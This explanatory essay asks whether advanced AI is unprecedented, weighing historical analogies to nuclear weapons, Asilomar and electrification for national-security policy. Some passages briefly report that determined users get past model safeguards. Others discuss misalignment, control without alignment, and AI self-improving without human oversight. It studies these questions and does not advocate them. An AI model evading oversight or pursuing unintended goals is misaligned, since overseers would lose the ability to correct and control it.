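# Is advanced AI an unprecedented technology? National security risks and the limits of historical comparison

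## What it would mean for AI to be unprecedented

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, programming, planning and diagnosis. Over the past few years, companies have built systems that can each do many of these tasks, and governments have begun to treat the most capable systems as a matter of public safety and national security. Some policymakers and researchers judge the danger by comparing AI to earlier technologies, such as electricity, nuclear weapons, aircraft and medicines. Others hold that AI has no precedent and that all such comparisons are misleading. But people who call AI "unprecedented" often make different claims, some of which are much easier to establish than others.

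### Basic terms

Public safety means protecting people from death, injury and grave loss, whether from accidents, crime, epidemics or power grid failures. National security means protecting a state, its population and its institutions from the most serious threats, above all hostile states and armed groups. A chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice harms public safety. A foreign spy agency that copies an AI system able to break into military networks endangers national security, even if nobody dies. A cyberattack on a country's hospitals harms both.

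Economists call a technology general-purpose when people use it across the economy, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" differently, to mean AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A system can meet that definition as soon as its developers finish it, but whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends on how people across the economy use it and build on it over many years.

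A dual-use technology can serve both civilian and harmful or military ends. For example, an AI system that writes working code can also help a criminal write malicious code. The term appeared in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, which required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to submit reports, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*.

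A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called model weights and stored as files, until the program's output becomes useful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights capture what the model has learned, so other people who obtain them can reuse and alter the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can also run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer cannot recall it after release. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so anyone may be able to download a model this year that is about as capable as last year's frontier models.

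An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and taking actions with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, whose answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, an agent can send an email, change a file or run a program itself.

As of December 2026, frontier models write software, answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics, and work as agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the programming ability of its model Claude with that of the company's top engineers. Casper and colleagues reported that by July models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that new models had raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Determined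 users can still get past the safeguards on such models.

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed exact definition. OpenAI has long defined it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that this definition reduces scientific and social questions to money, and that the term's popularity creates an illusion of consensus. "Human-level" is no more precise. People differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare a machine with "a human".

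More evidence about what models can do may not settle whether they count as AGI. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. Some commentators still deny that anyone will ever build AGI, while Amodei has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI. Anyone who claims that AGI would be unprecedented therefore needs to say what they mean by AGI, and evidence about current models bears only partly on the claim.

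Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Some expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) described superintelligence as typically a hypothetical form of intellect, though Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently warned that it was coming soon.

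The United States government now uses nearly the same word for something much broader. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's stated reason, as printed in Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, is that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the older term came into use. But the order keeps the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, including a program that forecasts a shop's sales.

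The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the statutory one. The order changes no statute and places no obligations on private parties, the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Usage remains mixed. Giella found that in early December some federal agencies still used both terms on the same web page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Below, lowercase "superintelligence" means the hypothetical future systems.

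### Four claims in one word

The following division separates four claims that speakers tend to conflate. It is a working tool and does not come from any published source.

The most modest claim that AI is unprecedented is that it has more of some property that older technologies already had, such as speed, low cost or wide availability. The intercontinental ballistic missile was unprecedented in this way. Bombers could already carry nuclear weapons between continents in hours, but the missile cut the journey to about half an hour, which left leaders very little time to check whether a warning was real. Such a change of degree can matter a great deal when it crosses a threshold that some institution depended on. Trump made a claim of degree when he told reporters that people were calling the technology "bigger than the industrial revolution, far bigger than the internet", as Business Today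 reported in *'AI is like fake news'*. Testing such a claim requires measuring the property and having some idea of the level at which existing arrangements fail.

AI might instead combine properties that earlier technologies had only separately, as small armed drones did. Hobbyists had flown radio-controlled aircraft for decades, armies had precision weapons, and shops sold cheap cameras. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars and carries a grenade to a chosen vehicle combines all three. Aviation regulators were used to registered aircraft with known pilots, and air forces had built their defences against expensive planes, so neither was ready for it. Listing a precedent for each property does not answer this kind of claim, because the properties may make one another more dangerous.

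A much stronger claim is that AI has a property no earlier technology had in any degree. The atomic bomb's blast was a far larger version of what chemical explosives already produced, but its radioactive fallout was new. Even then, whether the property counts as new depends on how it is described. Leaving radioactive dust far downwind was new, but making land dangerous to live on was not, because armies had poisoned wells and fields long before 1945. A single counterexample is enough to disprove this kind of claim. For example, AI is not the first technology to act without a person at the controls, because a governor automatically regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine. Anyone who makes that claim has to say more exactly what kind of acting they mean.

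The remaining claim is that the past gives no usable frequencies for estimating risk. Airliners make so many flights each year that safety authorities can say roughly how often they crash. Nobody can give a comparable failure rate for cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Volcanic eruptions offer a few natural cases, but no state has tried it on a global scale, and there is only one planet to try it on. A situation can be unprecedented in this sense even when every component is familiar. Without frequencies, a reassuring estimate is no better supported than an alarming one, and people have to reason from theory, experiments and near misses.

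None of these claims implies that AI is dangerous. X-ray photography was unprecedented, since it gave people their first pictures of the bones inside a living hand, and it has mostly been beneficial. Each claim also needs its own evidence. Showing that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology would not show that history has nothing to teach about it.

### A warning from 1955

People claimed that technology posed unprecedented dangers long before modern AI. One of the best-known claims came in 1955 from John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on early computers and the hydrogen bomb and had recently joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. According to The Free Press, most of them foresaw a fabulous future, but von Neumann predicted a crisis in *Can we survive technology?* (1955).

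Von Neumann argued that societies had run out of room to absorb the tensions that technology creates. Industry had supplied more energy, better means of control and faster communications, and each had made the others more effective. Human reaction times and habits had hardly changed, so people used the extra speed mainly to do larger things in the same time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, societies absorbed the resulting tensions by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. By the 1950s the effects of technology reached across the whole earth, so further expansion was impossible. The problem appeared first in weapons, where even a minor nuclear invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann expected the crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980.

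Von Neumann's claim is about degree, and the threshold is the point at which technology's effects reach the size of the earth. He did not blame any single wicked invention. Even nuclear weapons, he wrote, were "only extreme members of a genus" that included useful ways of releasing energy. He argued that banning the dangerous technologies would fail because the useful and the harmful are too closely connected to separate, and even military secrecy had never kept them apart for more than about five years. A worldwide ban would also need an authority so strong that it could exist only if states had already settled their quarrels. He thought the remaining option was to make a long series of small, correct decisions.

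The essay's forecasts have a mixed record. It anticipated the spread of automation and noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world. It also suggested that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would soon be steering the climate on a huge scale, neither of which has happened. Von Neumann did acknowledge that most first guesses about the effects of new technology turn out wrong.

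Some skepticism about the alarm over AI seems fair, since earlier generations raised similar alarms and 1980 arrived without a nuclear war. But the skepticism should probably be limited, because only the survivors of a danger can observe that a warning came to nothing, and the nuclear danger of 1955 has not gone away. Von Neumann's essay also complicates the case for alarm. In its closing paragraph, he takes comfort in the thought that humanity has faced "similar tests before" and has come through "after varying amounts of trouble". He evidently thought that the scale of a danger could be new even if the work of adjusting to it was not.

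### Why governments need an answer

If AI mainly has familiar properties to a greater degree, a state can extend its existing laws and agencies, such as those for product liability, computer crime and export controls. If AI combines properties that separate agencies handle, those agencies need at least a way to act together. The case for a new institution is strongest where AI has a property that lawmakers did not foresee, or where waiting to learn from accidents how often they occur would do too much harm. The United States created such an institution for atomic energy, the Atomic Energy Commission.

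The US government has so far mostly adapted existing institutions to deal with AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), declaring that the capabilities of advanced models "introduce new national security considerations" (quoted in DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order*, 2026). But the order assigns the secure deployment of frontier models to existing bodies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. It also disclaims any power to make developers obtain a licence, as Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out. The administration has since set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, but under an existing official, the director of national intelligence. Others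 want far more drastic measures. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions calls for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI and for military strikes to stop anyone from building it.

Both camps tend to overstate how much the novelty of a risk determines the right policy. People died on roads before cars replaced carriages, but the number of deaths grew so large that by 1970 the United States had a national road-safety agency. Conversely, an old statute may cover a new danger quite well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This dilemma becomes harder when there is less past data for estimating how often a harm will occur.

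### Four views

Those who compare AI with electricity expect a general-purpose technology that changes society over decades as people and firms learn to use it. They would rely on existing law and on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Those who compare it with nuclear weapons see a source of power so great that states must keep it from spreading to rivals and terrorists and deter one another from using it recklessly. Those who compare it with aircraft and medicines see a hazardous but manageable product. They think developers should have to show that it is safe before release, and that independent investigators should study accidents. Others hold that AI more capable than its makers would no longer be a tool, that humanity might get only one attempt at controlling it, and that no earlier technology shows how to do so.

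These camps differ in temperament and values, but they also disagree about facts: whether AI acts on its own, whether it gives small groups the power to do great harm, whether it moves too fast for institutions, and whether anyone can contain and inspect it.

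## How comparisons with past technologies work, and how they mislead

Three of the four views apply a lesson from an earlier technology to AI, and the fourth denies that any such lesson applies. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning since Aristotle, and foreign policy scholars have studied what happens when presidents rely on it. Their work shows how a comparison can lead to a false conclusion even when every similarity it lists is real.

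### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy moves from a past case to a new one in four steps. For example, someone who doubts that governments can restrict the spread of AI models might argue as follows:

1. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the United States government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption, which keeps messages secret.
2. Encryption software and AI models are alike, since both consist of files that people can copy and both are dual-use.
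3. The restrictions did not keep strong encryption from determined users.
4. So restrictions on AI models will probably fail as well.

The history is accurate. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recounts that the US government classed encryption products as munitions and limited their export. Motivated users got them anyway, and American software firms seem to have lost sales to foreign rivals. But an argument by analogy can have true premises and still reach a false conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones.

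The psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as a system of relations that holds in two cases, whether or not the things compared are similar (Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*). An encryption program does nothing that a chatbot does, but the argument above is about how a copyable file, the people who want it and a government trying to restrict it relate to one another.

Listing more similarities does not necessarily strengthen a comparison. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but nobody has yet found life on any of those planets. Turning on an axis does not produce living things, so more similarities of that kind would not have made Reid's conclusion much more likely.

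In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out the two cases in a table, with a column for each, which shows what such lists leave out. Each row shows whether the cases are alike in some respect, while each column shows how the properties of one case depend on each other, and in particular which of them caused the outcome. Known likenesses make up the positive analogy, and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the past case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The conclusion of the argument always starts in the neutral analogy, because if people already knew that AI shared the outcome, they would not need the comparison.

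Hesse held that the inference is good only if the shared properties are causally connected to the outcome, and only if no known difference removes an essential part of the cause. The encryption controls failed partly because the software was easy to copy and ran on ordinary computers. A small open-weight model that runs on a laptop shares both properties, so the precedent counts against trying to restrict it. A frontier model is also easy to copy, but it needs a building full of specialised chips to run, so the precedent is much weaker.

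Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Franklin guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it attracted electricity, and was right, without knowing of any causal link between this property and the other twelve. But Franklin concluded only that someone should do the experiment. An analogy can show that an idea is worth investigating without showing that it is probably true. Governments can rarely test a treaty or a new agency as easily as Franklin's successors could put up a metal rod, so they have good reason to ask what caused a precedent's outcome when they intend to rely on it.

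### What presidents did with history

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught future officials at Harvard, advised officials to write down what they know about a situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming before they make a decision. When someone brings up a past case, officials should list its similarities to the present one, then its differences. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the aim was to slow the "plunge toward action" and keep officials from accepting an analogy before examining it.

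One of Neustadt and May's cases was President Harry Truman's decision to send troops to South Korea in June 1950. Truman was thinking of the 1930s, when the democracies failed to stop one aggressor after another. The New York Review of Books noted that Neustadt and May supported the decision even though they thought Truman's analogies were false, so a bad comparison can accompany a defensible choice. The 1930s gave Truman a reason to resist an invader but no guidance on where to stop. That autumn, American forces pushed into North Korea and China entered the war.

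By 1965 the Korean War had itself become a precedent. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied that year's decisions on Vietnam, asking whether officials used history to think through their choices or only to justify choices they had already made. Khong concluded that analogies helped officials decide what kind of conflict they faced, how much was at stake and which options would succeed. The most influential analogy, Korea, suggested that intervention could save South Vietnam, but also that striking the North too hard might bring China into the war. This helps to explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual escalation over heavier bombing.

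George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea, the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable ally, and the enemy was an army that had crossed a border. In South Vietnam, it had no such mandate, the government kept changing, and much of the fighting was an insurgency. Ball preferred the comparison with France, which had lost its own war in Vietnam in 1954. He had done much of what Neustadt and May would later recommend, but he still lost the argument. Such a list seems to be a useful check for people who are still undecided, but it probably helps less once they have settled on a precedent.

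### Fifty-five things AI is like

The Rockefeller Foundation has drawn a parallel between the Vietnam dispute and today's search for metaphors for AI, though AI has many more candidates. In 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. The metaphors include a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a pollutant, the new electricity and autocomplete on steroids.

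Maas's main concern is that each description of a technology makes a particular policy seem appropriate. Calling AI a product, for example, suggests using product-safety law, although that law may not cover dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different legal consequences. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which helped justify creating a separate Cyber Command.

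It is less certain how much the choice of words matters. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law and order. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures modelled on public health, but they still favoured law and order, by a smaller margin. Maas suggests asking what any metaphor for AI leaves out and what else one could have chosen, rather than looking for the correct one. The metaphors also change quickly. The blog Making Science Public (2025) found that most of those in its 2024 catalogue had emphasised wonder and usefulness, but that barely a year later the metaphors in use had shifted.

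Vermeer limits the comparison to nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and focuses on a few traits that affect whether a government can control a technology, including how dangerous it is, how hard it is to enter the field and whether there are physical things to monitor. The advice depends on which of these traits AI has. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that states can track, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on norms, and treats encryption controls as a warning.

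This is more useful than simply saying that AI is like one of the four, although some of the entries are debatable. For instance, Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject and so counts genetic engineering as having no dual use. The scheme also can't be used to determine which of its conditions AI meets, and Vermeer concludes that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them".

### Whether differences spoil a comparison

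Critics of a comparison usually respond by listing differences, which Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks often misses the point. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), she searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI risk or governance that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history. She excluded works that discuss the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations. The remaining 43 works address four problems: how societies first try to control a powerful new technology, how rival states can avoid disaster, what international institutions and agreements to create, and how to regulate safety at home.

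Hatz found that these scholars use the nuclear comparison in three ways, none of which requires AI to be very similar to nuclear technology. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence and the arms race. They use it to identify approaches that will not work. They also use it to make radical proposals respectable, since eminent people such as the physicist Niels Bohr once urged governments to place atomic energy under international control. Hatz also claims that differences can make a comparison more valuable, because scholars learn something useful when they find that a successful nuclear policy depended on something AI lacks and so would fail for AI.

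That claim holds only where the two cases already share a mechanism. Suppose that inspectors can police nuclear material because it is scarce and detectable, and that AI software is neither. This difference counts against nuclear-style inspection of software only if scarcity and detectability are what make inspection work for any technology. Warheads are also heavy and software weighs nothing, but that difference is irrelevant to policy. Even when a policy loses one cause of its success, it may still work if there is a substitute. Several of the works Hatz reviews, for example, propose tracking AI chips instead of software.

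Some of the warnings also depend on similarities between the past and the present. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to hand its nuclear technology to an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Scholars who conclude that China would reject a similar plan for AI assume that rival states still think much as they did then.

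Borrowed concepts are safer because they yield hypotheses rather than conclusions. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a race for patents. In the model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Neither case alone would have led to this hypothesis, and researchers can now look for the effect among AI companies. Statesmen once took the radical proposals seriously, which shows that they were thinkable but not that they would have worked.

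Hatz's review shows how scholars use the nuclear comparison, but it cannot establish whether the lessons they draw are true. She selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so the fact that all 43 do so is not evidence for those lessons.

### Four common errors

People often compare technologies by the size of their effects and overlook their causes. Hatz notes that the case for the nuclear comparison often rests on how much harm is possible. But a pandemic could also kill as many people as a nuclear war, and inspections with radiation detectors would not help against a virus. The size of a danger is a reason to care about it, but the right response depends on how the harm comes about and why earlier remedies worked.

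Advocates can also choose a case to fit their policy, and with 55 comparisons available, they can find a precedent for almost anything. Someone who wants an international AI agency may cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still exists, without mentioning the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. Vermeer acknowledges choosing four technologies mainly because influential people had already proposed copying how governments handled them. That is a sensible way to test those proposals, but the four are not a fair sample of what usually happens to new technologies. A simple safeguard is to look for a case with the same supposed cause but a different outcome.

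People tend to remember past successes as tidier than they were. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls too simple the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders they had to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, and the main non-proliferation treaty came only in 1968. In between, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Hiroshima is therefore not a precedent for expecting quick agreement after a similar shock from AI.

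Finally, people mistake a single comparison for a complete account. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, recommends using three at once, comparing AI to nuclear technology in its risk of irreversible disaster, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone in how it spreads. Makrehchi would govern everyday uses with ordinary standards and audits, and reserve measures such as staged deployment and international coordination for extreme uses. This works as long as one can tell the two apart, which is hard when the model is dual-use.

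Makrehchi also offers tests for when the familiar patterns no longer hold, such as whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. These tests seem more valuable than the lenses, because people could use them to decide when to abandon a comparison. Makrehchi also argues that past upheavals, including nuclear weapons, eventually became governable. This reassurance is weaker because, as with the warnings of 1955, only survivors can look back and make that judgment.

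### A worked example: from Asilomar to an AI pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join segments of DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. Leading researchers stopped certain experiments and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. A committee recommended a voluntary worldwide moratorium on those experiments until scientists understood the hazards better. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should resume under specific restrictions, which soon became part of official US guidelines.

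Many people who worry about AI find this encouraging. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. The argument from Asilomar would be that biologists paused risky research voluntarily and safely, that AI researchers face a similar situation, and that they can therefore do the same. Hesse's columns, filled in mainly from Vermeer's account, look like this:

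| | DNA research, 1974–75 | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Researchers warned about their own work | Researchers and developers have given many of the warnings |
| Positive analogy | The risks were new and uncertain | The same |
| Negative analogy | Researchers broadly agreed that there were real risks | Researchers disagree about which risks are real |
| Negative analogy | The field was small, with modest commercial interests | Large companies and rival states compete |
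| Negative analogy | The work needed cell cultures and laboratories | The product is a set of files, though making it takes many chips |
| Neutral analogy | Scientists trusted a body that could organise agreement | It is unclear whether any body could do this |
| Neutral analogy | A voluntary pause held | This is the conclusion in question |

The similarities in the table explain why researchers wanted a pause, but not why it held. Vermeer attributes this to the shared norms of a small community, its agreement about the risks, and the narrow, technical nature of the questions. All of these are missing or much weaker in AI. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without a consensus on the risks, and notes that people, including many of its signatories, promptly ignored the 2023 proposal.

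Vermeer's explanation can be tested against later events in genetics. After 2013, the precise gene-editing tool CRISPR made it possible to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Scientists again called for a moratorium, but this time the questions were ethical as well as technical, and more people and money were involved. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of the work and had not stopped it. When prominent scientists proposed a global moratorium the next year, many of their colleagues opposed it. Geneticists, with some of the same institutions involved, could not repeat their earlier success once they no longer agreed. This supports Vermeer's explanation, but several things changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most.

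Later accounts also simplify the history of Asilomar. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) states that everyone observed the moratorium, and Paul Berg, one of its organisers, remembered it the same way in 2008. The Soviet delegates joined the consensus at the meeting, but their government was by then building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The moratorium restrained scientists who wanted to be careful, but the guidelines did nothing to stop the Soviet programme.

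One often-cited difference between AI and the research discussed at Asilomar, how immediate the dangers seemed, has become less important. Eden reports a 2015 study by Katja Grace, which found that the dangers discussed at Asilomar had seemed "overwhelmingly immediate", whereas human-level AI then looked at least fifteen years away. Given current models' knowledge of biological weapons, at least some AI dangers are now immediate too. Vermeer accepts that a serious incident might create the missing agreement, though even then a pause might need trusted organisations to turn the alarm into rules.

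The Asilomar precedent gives little support to a voluntary halt across the whole AI industry. It gives more support to a pause on a few kinds of experiment that most researchers already fear, with a date for deciding how to resume, because that is closer to what the biologists did. It has little bearing on a pause that governments impose by law, which would depend on inspection and penalties rather than researchers' goodwill.

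## The view that AI is like electricity

Economic historians know fairly well why electricity took so long to change how people worked, so researchers can check whether the same cause applies to AI. The fullest case for the comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

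Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Their forecast covers AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but not what might come after it. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

### The factory and the electric motor

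In the 1980s computers were widespread, but economists found little sign of them in productivity figures. The economic historian Paul David thought electricity had once presented the same puzzle. David (1990) noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors took about two more decades to supply half of that power.

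A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners had to put certain machines near the engine, whether or not that suited the order of production. The first owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept everything else, and productivity barely improved.

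*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how owners then divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, and eventually gave every machine a motor and got rid of the shafts. This let them build factories on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

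The table uses horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | All factory power (million horsepower) | Motors as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 4% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 28.4 | 55% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 82% |

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives a slightly lower share for 1929, 78 per cent, and notes that this was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. The economic gains also came late. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War. They attribute this to new factories designed around electric power, which needed less capital and produced more per worker. Growth sped up in 13 of the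 14 major branches of manufacturing, so the cause was probably not specific to one industry.

### Why AI might spread at a similar speed

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion, which corresponds to rebuilding the factory, is the change in organisations, laws and habits that makes widespread use possible. Developers can improve their models every few months, while diffusion takes decades.

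Each stage has its own obstacles. A sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, and practising lawyers do much else. Some of the knowledge an AI system would need is a trade secret or exists only in the unwritten habits of an office. Where researchers have to learn by experimenting on people, as with new drugs, society limits how fast they may go.

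Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a close reading of the essay, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after playing against itself for three hours. After about 20 years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars were still not available on freeways or in snow, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads. How quickly AI transforms a field may depend on whether its tasks are more like chess or driving.

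The need for generators and wires slowed the spread of electricity. AI mostly avoids this obstacle, because a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a capability without using it productively. They accept that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly, and think it explains why AI seems to be spreading much faster than it is.

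Newman raises the more serious difficulty that AI might be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced people to reorganise their work. That would remove the cause of the delay David described. New firms with nothing to reorganise might also out-compete the slower ones.

### Why people would stay in control

The essay's argument about control depends on distinguishing intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that AI alone will greatly surpass them at most real tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

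They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. They prefer to test systems before use, monitor them, install circuit breakers that stop a system when it goes outside set limits, and give it no more access than its task requires. Having a person approve every action would lose most of the benefit of automation and lead reviewers to approve actions without properly checking them. They think firms will mostly adopt these controls voluntarily, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable, and that regulation should add to the pressure.

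Newman concludes that the essay depends on a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and on people choosing not to give up oversight for speed. The history of electricity gives some support to the prediction but little evidence about the choice, because factory owners never had to decide how much judgement to leave to a motor.

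### Stopping harm close to where it happens

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise when people use it, not when they develop it. They therefore want most defences against accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment to be near the point of use.

For accidents, they compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. States raced to build warheads but not power stations. Accidents at power stations harmed people nearby, and the public backlash held the industry back in many countries. If firms start to cut corners on AI to keep up with rivals, they think the regulator of that industry should deal with it. In 2025 they saw the United States and China competing to develop models, but not rushing to use them carelessly. They agree that military AI is a real concern but leave it out of their analysis, which is a large omission for a question about national security.

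Misuse is harder to prevent inside the model. Determined users get past a model's safeguards, and some misuse does not require doing so. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which might be marketing or might be phishing, an attempt to trick someone into giving up a password. The model cannot distinguish the two, but the recipient's email provider has a better chance because it can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

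Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks, and would rely on the controls described above to limit what a misaligned system could do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, denies that control is sufficient without alignment and objects to setting aside a category of risks as speculative. Members of the project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The second objection seems right as far as it goes, because a lack of evidence about how likely a disaster is does not show that it is unlikely.

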